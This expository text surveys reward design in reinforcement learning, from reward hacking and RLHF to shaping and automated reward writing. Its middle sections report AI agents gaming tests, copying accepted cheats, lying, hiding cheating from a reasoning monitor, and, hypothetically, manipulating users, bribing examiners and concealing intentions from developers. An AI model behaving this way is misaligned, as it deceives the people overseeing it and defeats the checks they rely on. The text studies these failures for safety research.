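Modal tasks are a more serious problem for general intelligence than the tablet task, because remembering the past doesn't solve them. A general agent will enter buildings its designer has never seen. To express the instruction there, the reward would have to depend on a map or a learned model of the building. Algorithms for some modal tasks already exist, mostly in research on preventing agents from causing unwanted side effects.

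### Limits on goals and limits on ability

Richer ways of stating goals make learning harder. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 of them, including vector rewards, reward machines and logical formulas about time. A few can express everything the rest can, but the researchers suspect no current method can optimise these in general. Several of the more practical ones can each express a task that the others cannot.

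The critics' premise is therefore partly right mathematically. A designer who uses Markov rewards with a fixed description of the state cannot express every goal, and sometimes no single reward works for every environment. But none of the proofs depends on who chooses the reward. An agent that wrote its own reward would face the same four cases in the tablet table and need the same remedies, such as a better memory, a vector of rewards or a model of its surroundings.

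The proofs concern how a reward ranks policies, so they also do not show that agents trained on rewards lack general ability. A reward that ranks some policies wrongly can still take great skill to maximize, as can a bad proxy.

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence also covers most of these goals. Its environments can base rewards on the whole history, so one environment could reward giving exactly one tablet a day, and the environment for each building could penalise a robot for going through that building's locking doors. But the measure leaves out goals that break the first four axioms, such as strict priorities. An agent could therefore score almost perfectly and still have no reward that specifies putting safety before everything else.

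## Rewards that miss the designer's aim, and learning them from people

Many rewards go wrong even though a correct one exists, because the designer writes down something slightly different from what they want. The designer doesn't notice because the written reward and the correct one agree on everything the agent does at first. The two may later score its behaviour differently because the agent improves and finds behaviour the designer never considered, or because the world contains something the training environment did not.

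### A boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that an agent that scored high would also race well.

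The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its laps to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its average score was 20% higher than human players'.

For anyone trying to race, points and progress go together because a boat that follows the route hits more targets. But training favours any behaviour that earns points, including the rare kind that earns them without progress, and this is called reward hacking. Here the reward itself was wrong, whereas the agents that ignored CoinRun's coin had learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

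### When a written reward is safe to maximise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which the agent actually maximises. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

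An agent that switches from π′ to π then earns more proxy reward while the designer gets less of what they want. If no such pair exists, a change that raises the proxy return never leaves the designer with less of what they want.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each row of the table lists, in that order, the value of cleaning each room.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Reason |
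|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no | Leaving out one room never reverses a preference. |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes | The proxy prefers the attic to the other two rooms together. |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no | Attic and bedroom really are worth more than the kitchen. |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | The kitchen is worth more than attic and bedroom together. |

When the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, as the table assumes, a designer can therefore leave out things that matter little compared with what remains. But if the robot can also act at random, even the proxy in the first row is hackable. Under that proxy, a robot that cleans only the attic, on half of all days, earns 0.5 a day. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, earns 0, even though it does twice as much good.

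Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The same is true if the agent is limited to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. Safe proxies that differ from the true reward always exist when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, but a neural network's policies do not form a short list.

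The theorem implies that a reward for a single task, such as washing dishes, is bound to be hackable if it is used as a proxy for everything its designer cares about.

However, the definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts any pair of policies that the proxy ranks wrongly, even if training would never reach them. For example, a policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would score badly on a dishwashing reward, but an agent trained to wash dishes is very unlikely to learn it. In an experiment that Skalse and colleagues cite, Pan and colleagues wrote flawed rewards for nine settings, and optimising them led to hacking in five.

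Two later papers set weaker requirements. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one under that policy, as average speed correlates with shorter commutes. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) seeks a guarantee for only two policies, a trusted reference and the best policy under a repaired reward. Both approaches fit the boat better than the strict definition does, because the complaint is that it raced worse than people do.

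### Language models that cheat on tests

According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well. For example, a coding agent may write a program that recognises a test and prints the expected answer.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how such cheating spreads, using 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and the only way to pass it was a trick the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

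When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, and 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. The cause was a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated after seeing one in the record. The agents may have taken acceptance as permission, and the teammate's code also showed them a method that worked.

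In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. Within a single conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted often cheated again on a new problem, but the effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied a cheat, and in all 84 cases where it saw one accepted, it reported the faulty test.

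It is debatable whether this is reward hacking. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes objects to using the term for o3, an earlier OpenAI model that lied and cheated while people were using it, because a model in use receives no reward. o3 might have learned to cheat from a hackable reward in training, but the cheating alone doesn't prove that. The same applies to Vaid's agents, whose weights were fixed. The experiments do show how readily capable models exploit a faulty check, and a developer who used that check as a training reward would be rewarding them for exploiting it.

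Penalising cheating can make it harder to detect. Vaid describes an experiment in which Baker and colleagues (2025) used a monitor to detect cheating from a model's written reasoning. When they made the monitor part of the training reward, it became another proxy, and strongly optimised agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it.

### Whether hacking limits ability

Capable agents can hack their rewards. The boat agent timed its laps precisely, and the agents in Vaid's first experiment wrote their own code for the cheat instead of pasting a teammate's. But a hacking agent may lack the skill that the reward was supposed to teach.

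Suppose a coding agent gets 1 point whenever its program passes the tests. If it can write correct programs for 60% of problems, honest work earns an average of 0.6 points per problem, while a cheat that always passes earns 1. Even if the agent learned to solve 90% of problems, honest work would earn less than cheating, so the reward gives it no reason to become a better programmer. A faulty test like Vaid's is worse, because correct code earns nothing and training would discourage it.

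This also weakens the reward-is-enough hypothesis. If the agent rewarded for round pebbles could simply alter the counter, it would not need to understand tides or run a corporation. How much a hack limits what an agent learns therefore depends on how difficult the hack is, since circling a lagoon takes little skill but deceiving an attentive supervisor for years would take a great deal.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

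Designers make fewer mistakes if they test their rewards, but they can only test in situations they have thought of. To allow for this, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and take into account which environment the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target. She expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and discourages walking on grass, but doesn't account for lava. A robot that takes the reward literally treats lava as harmless and may walk straight through it.

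As in the successor-feature method, the reward for a path is a weighted sum, w · φ. The features φ count what happens on the path, such as steps on grass or steps on lava. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, w\* the weights she really wants, and φ̃ the average features of the paths the robot would take in the training environment if it followed w̃. The model assumes that

P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β w\* · φ̃)

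Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she likes in the environment she is thinking about. β measures how good she is at designing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the probability of each possible w\* from w̃.

The training environment contains no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero, and the lava weight in w\* doesn't affect the probability. Alice would have written the same reward whether she hated lava or didn't mind it, so if the two possibilities were equally likely at first, they remain equally likely.

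Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point for each step. One route takes four steps and crosses a cell of lava, while another takes six steps and avoids it. If lava is harmless, the routes score 6 and 4. If crossing it loses 10 points, they score −4 and 4. A cautious robot that compares the worst cases will take the longer route.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in small gridworlds. Robots that took the reward literally entered the lava more often than robots that used inverse reward design. The method also helped in a simple version of reward hacking. Two sensors always agreed about the terrain in training, but in the test one sensor read some lava as the target while the other read it as grass. The robot that used inverse reward design went to the target on which both sensors agreed.

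In a harder test, the robot had no lava detector and saw each cell as 50 numbers. It still avoided lava fairly well when Alice's reward used those numbers directly. It did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that could only label cells as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

This partly answers the critics' claim that no designer can write a reward for situations they did not foresee. Alice's reward leaves out lava, but the robot does not have to conclude that she doesn't care about it. However, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a robot that avoids unfamiliar things will also avoid good ones, such as a giant pot of gold, and they suggest that it ask the designer about them. Their method also requires solving a planning problem for each reward it considers, and it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features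 the robot can observe.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Alice could also judge what the robot does instead of writing a reward. People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not define or demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot with an unfamiliar body. But deep RL agents may need thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can score all of it.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore trained a reward model, a neural network that predicts human judgements and supplies the reward. Three processes run at the same time:

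1. The agent acts and learns to maximise the reward model's output.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better.
3. The reward model adjusts its weights to fit the person's choices so far.

The reward model assigns a reward to each moment of a clip. If R(A) and R(B) are the totals for clips A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

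P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Suppose clip A shows a boat following the course, clip B shows it circling a lagoon, and the model gives them total rewards of 2 and 1. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. The training error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if the person chooses B. If the person chooses A, training widens the gap between the totals. A gap of 2 would raise the prediction to 88% and lower the error to 0.13.

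Only the gap between the two totals matters, so adding 5 to both would leave the prediction unchanged. The difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win in much the same way. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to about 71% and keeps any single answer from influencing the model too much.

The method needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience. Christiano and colleagues taught agents most of the robot tasks and Atari games they tried using between fifteen minutes and five hours of a person's time, without showing the agents the original rewards. About an hour was enough to teach the backflip. On some tasks, agents trained on human feedback did better than those trained on the real reward, perhaps because people gave credit for partial progress.

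A reward model might well have kept the boat on course. OpenAI suggested that very little human feedback could have been enough, because almost anyone who saw the boat circling would have objected.

### Optimising a reward model too far

A reward model is also a proxy, and an agent can exploit its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on about 90,000 of its choices between two answers. They then optimised a language model's answers for a smaller model's score and tracked the gold model's score.

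The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the small model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to the curve. They measured the distance d between the original and the optimised language model as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the system simply generates n answers and picks the one the small model scores highest, the gold score is

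R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d).

With α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the first formula, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. It falls to 0.75 at d = 3, which corresponds to picking the best of about 22,000. The extra search mostly finds answers that the small model overrates.

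Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. In this experiment, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model.

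The problem remains in some newer methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too. Correcting for the tendency to write longer answers did not prevent the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a developer should optimise with a given number of human comparisons, since that number affects both the height and the position of the peak.

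These results are a warning about fixed reward models. Gao and colleagues collected no new judgements as the language model changed, so the reward model had to score answers unlike those it had learned from. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training helped prevent the agent from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. This method requires people who can tell good behaviour from bad, however unfamiliar the agent's behaviour becomes.

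### The ceiling of human judgement

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, who both worked on "Reward is enough", object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", where an expert rates an agent's action without seeing its consequences. An agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that the expert underrates, which limits how well it can perform.

They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens in the world. A person can still provide them. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty supplies a grounded reward, while an expert who reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will be good is prejudging it. Both rewards are external, but only the taster's can reveal that a strange recipe works.

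The ceiling is probably higher than their argument suggests, because people can recognise achievements far beyond their own abilities. Christiano and colleagues' raters could see when the robot landed a backflip, even though they could not have controlled it through one themselves. The ceiling is lowest where quality is hard to see in advance, as with a scientific experiment or an unusual opening in Go.

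An agent that maximises one grounded signal, such as profit or exam results, can't serve whatever goal a user happens to have. Silver and Sutton propose a reward network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and combines many measured signals into one reward. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps if the user wants to get fitter, or be the user's exam results if they want to learn Spanish.

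The user's feedback then adjusts the combination. Suppose the network starts by giving 1 point for every thousand steps and 1 point for every hour of sleep. A day with 20,000 steps and five hours of sleep scores 25, and a day with 10,000 steps and eight hours of sleep scores 18, so the agent encourages longer walks. The user complains of exhaustion, and the network raises the value of an hour's sleep to 4 points. The two days now score 40 and 42, so the agent encourages more sleep instead. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels. The upper level chooses a reward that satisfies the user, and the lower level maximises that reward, so a little human feedback can direct a lot of learning.

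Such a reward would keep only the external source, one of the four properties that critics tend to object to together. It is a sketch, though, and Silver and Sutton report no experiments with it.

### Agents that influence what they are told to want

Armstrong and colleagues warn about agents that steer the reward they are learning, and their warning applies here because the user's feedback changes the reward. In their example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue. Becoming a banker would earn a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, and becoming a doctor would earn 1 under the doctor reward function. The answer from the first parent asked determines which function applies. If the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its own reward by choosing whom to ask.

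A learning process is called riggable if the agent's actions can shift, on average, the reward function that the process learns. In an uninfluenceable process, facts outside the agent's control determine the reward function, and the agent can only find out what it is.

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a gridworld version of the story. In one test, both parents would have said "doctor", but until the agent asked, it gave each career a probability of one half. It learned to avoid both parents and go straight for the banker's money. This had a nominal value of ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, after a 0.1 penalty for the step, but earned −0.1 under the correct reward function. Either parent's answer would have ruled out the reward for the banker's money, so the agent did better by its own estimate by not asking.

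As a remedy, they also suggest telling the agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on. Nothing the agent does can change that reward, so it has no reason to write the reward itself, as it would if told to maximise whatever someone writes down in an hour's time. In the gridworld, an agent built this way went directly for the doctor's stethoscope and earned 0.9.

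The remedy is hard to combine with Silver and Sutton's proposal. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent runs, and that the alternative requires designers to settle a great deal in advance. The reward network relies on people modifying it while the agent runs. A designer who wants a reward that adapts to the user therefore has to accept some risk that the agent will influence the user to increase its reward.

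### Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will consist of reinforcement learning agents, but disagrees that their plan would make such agents do what users want. A highly capable agent rewarded for a user's step count could force the user to exercise, or take the step counter and attach it to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the agent could force the user to report being satisfied.

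Adjusting the mixture of reward signals doesn't help if every mixture is dangerous. Byrnes imagines a network that chooses weights for 100 signals, and describes the set of possible rewards as "a 100-dimensional snake pit". Byrnes admits that this is only one reading of a brief proposal.

In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress and change course before it did too much harm, though he adds that a lot of research is still necessary. Byrnes answers that such a system could raise its reward by manipulating the signs of distress.

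Byrnes gives examples, but no proof, to support the claim that every mixture is dangerous. Skalse and colleagues' theorem makes it plausible that every mixture is hackable, but an agent may not find the hack or be able to carry it out. For example, an agent that can only send messages to a phone cannot force anyone to exercise. The objection is strongest for agents that can act freely in the world and outwit the people supervising them.

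Byrnes accepts that ordinary debugging works for weaker agents. Developers train an agent, watch what it does, change the reward or the environment if they dislike it, and train it again. OpenAI could have fixed the boat by rewarding progress around the course. Byrnes expects this to work for some time, but to fail once an agent can foresee that its developers will change it and hides its intentions to prevent that. Asking only for short-term results, such as better fitness within the next hour, would reduce the danger but would also give up the long-term planning that makes such agents valuable. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes adds that the problem will be worse for these agents than for current language models, because programmers write reward functions in code, not in natural language.

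Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists, although nobody has found one, and he doesn't expect that to stop companies from building powerful and profitable agents. The critics expect a flawed reward to leave an agent narrow and easily broken, whereas Byrnes fears that an agent with one could run a business, bribe an examiner and hide both from its user.

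## Reward shaping and automated reward design

A reward can express the designer's aim exactly and still teach an agent nothing. A chess program that gets a point only for winning will almost never get one if it plays random moves against a strong opponent. Researchers call a reward like this sparse, because it is zero at nearly every step. Defenders of designer-supplied rewards reply that the designer can add rewards to guide the agent, which is called reward shaping, or have a language model write them.

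### Why random exploration fails

An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and with a sparse reward it learns nothing until it happens to reach the reward. In a corridor where any step left sends the agent back to the start, an agent that steps left or right at random takes 14 steps on average to reach a goal three steps to the right. The average rises to about two million steps for a goal 20 steps away and about two trillion for one 40 steps away.

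An agent that reaches the reward still has to work out which of its earlier actions helped. This is the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as the task gets longer.

Self-play solves the exploration problem in some games. When two copies of an agent play Go, one of them has to win however badly they both play, so even random moves earn a reward. This is partly why AlphaZero could learn from game results alone. A robot making random moves would almost never assemble a bicycle, so it would almost never earn a reward for finishing one.

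### A bonus that leads in circles

A corridor has three cells, A, B and C, followed by a goal. The agent starts in A and can step either way. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount rate, γ, is 0.9. Walking straight to the goal takes three steps, so the return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81.

Suppose the designer wants to encourage progress and adds a bonus of 0.5 each time the agent enters B. The direct route is now worth 0.5 + 0.81 = 1.31. But the agent can also step back and forth between A and B forever, collecting the bonus on every other step:

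0.5 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63

The best policy is therefore never to reach the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm saw a similar result in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a destination and it learned to ride in a loop.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a type of bonus that can't cause this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which works rather like height on a hill. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

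γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains by climbing and loses by coming down again. To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the discounted bonuses along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each later potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Only the potential of the starting state remains, provided that the goal has a potential of 0. (If the episode never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to zero.) The agent can't choose where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

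With potentials of 0 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.8 for C and 0 for the goal, the rewards in the corridor become:

| Move | Extra reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 | 0.45 |
| B to A | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 | 0.22 |
| C to B | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.8 | −0.35 |
| C to goal | 0.9 × 0 − 0.8 | 0.2 |

A trip from A to B and back is now worth 0.45 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0, so the agent gains nothing by looping. The direct route is worth 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.81, the same as without shaping, but the agent now gets a reward for its first step in the right direction.

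### What the designer has to know

The ideal potentials are the true values of the states under the best policy, which are 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for A, B and C. Every correct move then earns 0 and every mistake earns a negative reward immediately, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, develops shaping methods for an expert teacher who already has the best policy and its values and wants to pass them on efficiently. Ng and colleagues suggest using rough estimates of the values, based on the distance to the goal or on the subgoals the agent has reached.

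Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent given potential-based bonuses learns exactly as it would without them if the potentials were added to its initial value estimates. Potential-based shaping is therefore another way to follow Sutton and Barto's advice to put prior knowledge into the initial value estimates.

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling can make a bad policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. In the corridor, the bonus for entering B is harmless if it is below 0.19, because the direct route is still worth more than the loop. If the goal were ten cells further away, the limit would fall to about 0.07. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) identifies every change that preserves a given task's optimal policies,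 but a designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face can't use that result.

### OpenAI Five

Designers often shape rewards without this guarantee. OpenAI Five, a team of five agents, learned the video game Dota 2 by self-play and beat the world champions in April 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base. A game takes about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 moves for each hero, so a reward for winning would arrive very late.

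The developers added rewards for things that human players generally consider good. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists rewards of 5 for winning, 6 for destroying an enemy barracks, 0.006 for each unit of gold and −1 for dying. The reward for killing an enemy hero was −0.6, because the gold and experience from a kill already earned so much reward that the developers wanted to reduce the total.

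They then adjusted these rewards in three ways:

- **Opponents.** They subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes, so the two teams could not both profit from the same events.
- **Time.** Heroes become far more powerful as a game goes on, so late events would have dominated learning. Every reward except the one for winning therefore shrank by 40% for each ten minutes of play. After 40 minutes, a barracks was worth only about 0.8.
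- **Teamwork.** A hero's final reward was (1 − τ) times its own reward plus τ times the team's average. If one hero earns 5 and the others nothing, it keeps all 5 when τ is 0, and each hero gets 1 when τ is 1. The developers raised τ during training, so that heroes learned to fight individually before they learned to cooperate.

The developers modelled this loosely on potential-based shaping but acknowledge that its guarantees don't apply. For example, a hero who gains gold and then loses it keeps the reward, whereas potential-based shaping would cancel it. Without those guarantees, a shaped reward can favour something other than winning. In *Gym-μRTS* (2021), the shaped reward for a simpler strategy game gives 10 for winning and 4 for each combat unit the agent produces, so three units earn more than a victory.

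OpenAI (2018) also tested how much the extra rewards mattered by rewarding an agent only for winning or losing in a version of Dota with one hero on each side. The best agent with a shaped reward reached a skill rating of 90, while the win-or-lose agent learned about ten times more slowly and reached 70, roughly the level of a semi-professional. In a later, small-scale test with full teams, win-or-lose agents reached a rating of 155, on a scale where a hand-coded program scored about 100 and the version that beat the champions scored 254. They played the opening poorly but learned to coordinate fights later in the game. That test also lengthened the agents' planning horizon from three minutes to an hour, so the reward was not the only difference.

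The developers had directly rewarded creep blocking, in which a hero stands in the way of its own side's computer-controlled soldiers to slow them down. But a two-against-two agent, left training while a team member was on holiday, learned the skill without any reward for it. At least in Dota, the extra rewards mainly sped up learning, because agents could learn much of the same behaviour by playing to win. Self-play made this possible, as it did for AlphaZero.

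### How a racing agent's reward grew

Gran Turismo Sophy is an agent that Sony AI trained to race in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. The obvious way to reward a fast lap is to give a fixed penalty for each moment that passes, but an agent trained this way never learned to complete the track. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) instead rewarded each metre of progress along the course. Within a day or two, the agent was faster than 95% of the human players in their data.

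The agent could also make progress by cutting corners, so while the car was off the course, they gave no reward for progress and applied a penalty that grew with the square of its speed. When they put other cars on the track, the agent learned to follow opponents that were fast enough, because this earned plenty of reward for progress without the risk of a crash. They then added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby opponents and an equal penalty for losing it. Without the penalty, the agent could have collected the bonus repeatedly by dropping back and overtaking the same car, much like the agent that steps in and out of B.

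Sportsmanship was harder to reward because human stewards decide who is to blame for a collision, and their rules are ambiguous. Wurman and colleagues tried to write penalties that assigned blame, but as they made these penalties more accurate, stewards and test drivers found the resulting agents much too aggressive. They settled on penalising every collision, whoever caused it, with extra penalties for those that were probably unacceptable. On the fastest track, raising the general penalty made the agent timid, so they added a separate penalty for unsporting collisions. The finished reward had eight components, which they weighted by hand.

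Sophy's team lost to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70 in July 2021. After further changes to its training, network and rewards, it won the rematch in October by 104 to 52.

In Nature's *Peer Review File*, one referee objected that training Sophy took "plenty of human guidance" in designing the reward, choosing the training situations and selecting the final agent, and that nothing showed the method would work on any other task. Another referee noticed that three Sophy cars had fought among themselves and fallen behind the leaders. The referee said an experienced driver would have followed the car ahead for a while and caught up with the pack, and blamed the passing bonus for rewarding overtaking over too short a time. Wurman and colleagues report a similar weakness, that Sophy overtakes at the first opportunity on a straight even when this leaves its opponent enough room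 to pass it again. The bonus taught Sophy to race, but also to overtake whether or not this helped it win.

### Language models that write reward code

Mathewson treats both projects as evidence that success depends on human reward design, and concludes that people should stop writing reward functions by hand. According to a survey cited by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners design rewards by trial and error, and 89% consider their own rewards suboptimal. Eureka hands this trial and error to a language model, GPT-4:

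1. The language model reads a description of the task and the code of the simulated environment, with any existing reward removed. It writes 16 reward functions as Python code.
2. The system trains a separate agent on each one.
3. A fitness function, F, scores how well each trained agent performs the task.
4. The language model gets back the best reward function, its score, and a record of how each component of the reward changed during training. It writes 16 revised versions, and the process repeats.

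The record helps explain why a reward worked or failed, which the score alone cannot do. If one component hardly changed, for instance, the agent probably learned little from it. The language model might then alter a constant, replace a formula or add a component, such as a penalty for spinning an object too fast. Eureka writes 400 reward functions for each task, over five separate runs of five rounds each.

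Ma, Liang and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot. Its rewards outperformed those written by the tasks' designers on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%, even though the training settings had been tuned to suit the human rewards. Using Eureka's rewards and a series of progressively harder tasks, a simulated hand also learned to spin a pen rapidly between its fingers, which human-written rewards had not achieved.

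But people had already written F. On 20 of the tasks, F only checks whether the agent succeeded, so it is itself a sparse reward that defines the goal, and Eureka automates the shaping. Eureka's rewards have no guarantee like Ng and colleagues', so Eureka tests them with F instead. If a reward trains an agent to run in circles, the agent gets a low score on F and the search discards that reward. The search would not correct a mistake in F, and among hundreds of rewards it might well find one that exploits the mistake.

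Later systems mostly change how the search works. *R^2E* (2026) gives parallel copies of the language model different roles so that they don't all propose similar rewards. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) divides a task into short subtasks that need only simple rewards. *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robots that move through crowds, still relies on people to supply measures of success, constraints and a first draft of the reward.

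### Replacing the success measure

For a task like good sportsmanship, F may be as hard to write as the reward, so Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) did without F in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. They gave a language model one instruction, to win races while obeying the rules and being a good sport. In each round, the model wrote ten reward functions, and the system trained agents on five of them. A second model, which could interpret video as well as text, compared the agents in pairs to find the best one. Before the next round, one of the researchers described in words what that agent was doing wrong. After four rounds, the system trained a final agent on the best reward.

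They ran the whole process ten times and compared it with two simpler versions. In the table, a final agent is valid if it spent no more time colliding or off the course than the worst of five Sophy agents.

| Version | Valid agents | Agents that finished higher than Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, human feedback | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human feedback | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
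| Ten rewards per round, feedback from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

A few sentences from a person could thus replace a great deal of expert work on the reward, and sometimes improve on it. How well an agent raced had almost no relationship with how similar its reward was to Sophy's, so the winning rewards were not copies of Sophy's.

Without human feedback, however, most runs produced agents that broke the rules. The model's comparisons of agents matched those of human judges 74% of the time, and the judges agreed with one another 79% of the time, so the model was not obviously the cause. The fully automatic version had no person to notice which kinds of bad behaviour still needed correcting. The researchers also had to decide how to measure fair racing for the final comparison, and they included time off the course after seeing agents take illegal shortcuts.

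### Easier goals and new goals

Potential-based shaping can't resolve the critics' objection that a narrow reward produces a narrow agent, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. An agent with a perfectly shaped reward for balancing a pole still learns only to balance a pole.

Potential-based shaping does help the defenders with the problem of delayed rewards. The pebble collector that Silver and colleagues imagined could get stuck on its beach, because learning to read and negotiate would bring it more pebbles only much later. A designer could assign higher potentials to states in which the agent has acquired these skills, so that it earns some reward as soon as it learns each one. If the designer is wrong about which skills help, the agent may learn more slowly, but the best policy is still the one that collects the most pebbles. The designer still has to guess which skills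 will be useful, which is hardest in an unforeseen situation.

Other additions to the reward can give the agent new goals, good or bad. Sophy's developers wanted clean racing as well as victory, so their collision penalties added a goal rather than hinting at how to win. The penalties broadened the agent's task, but only in ways the developers had thought of. The bonus for passing other cars also taught Sophy a habit that could lose races.

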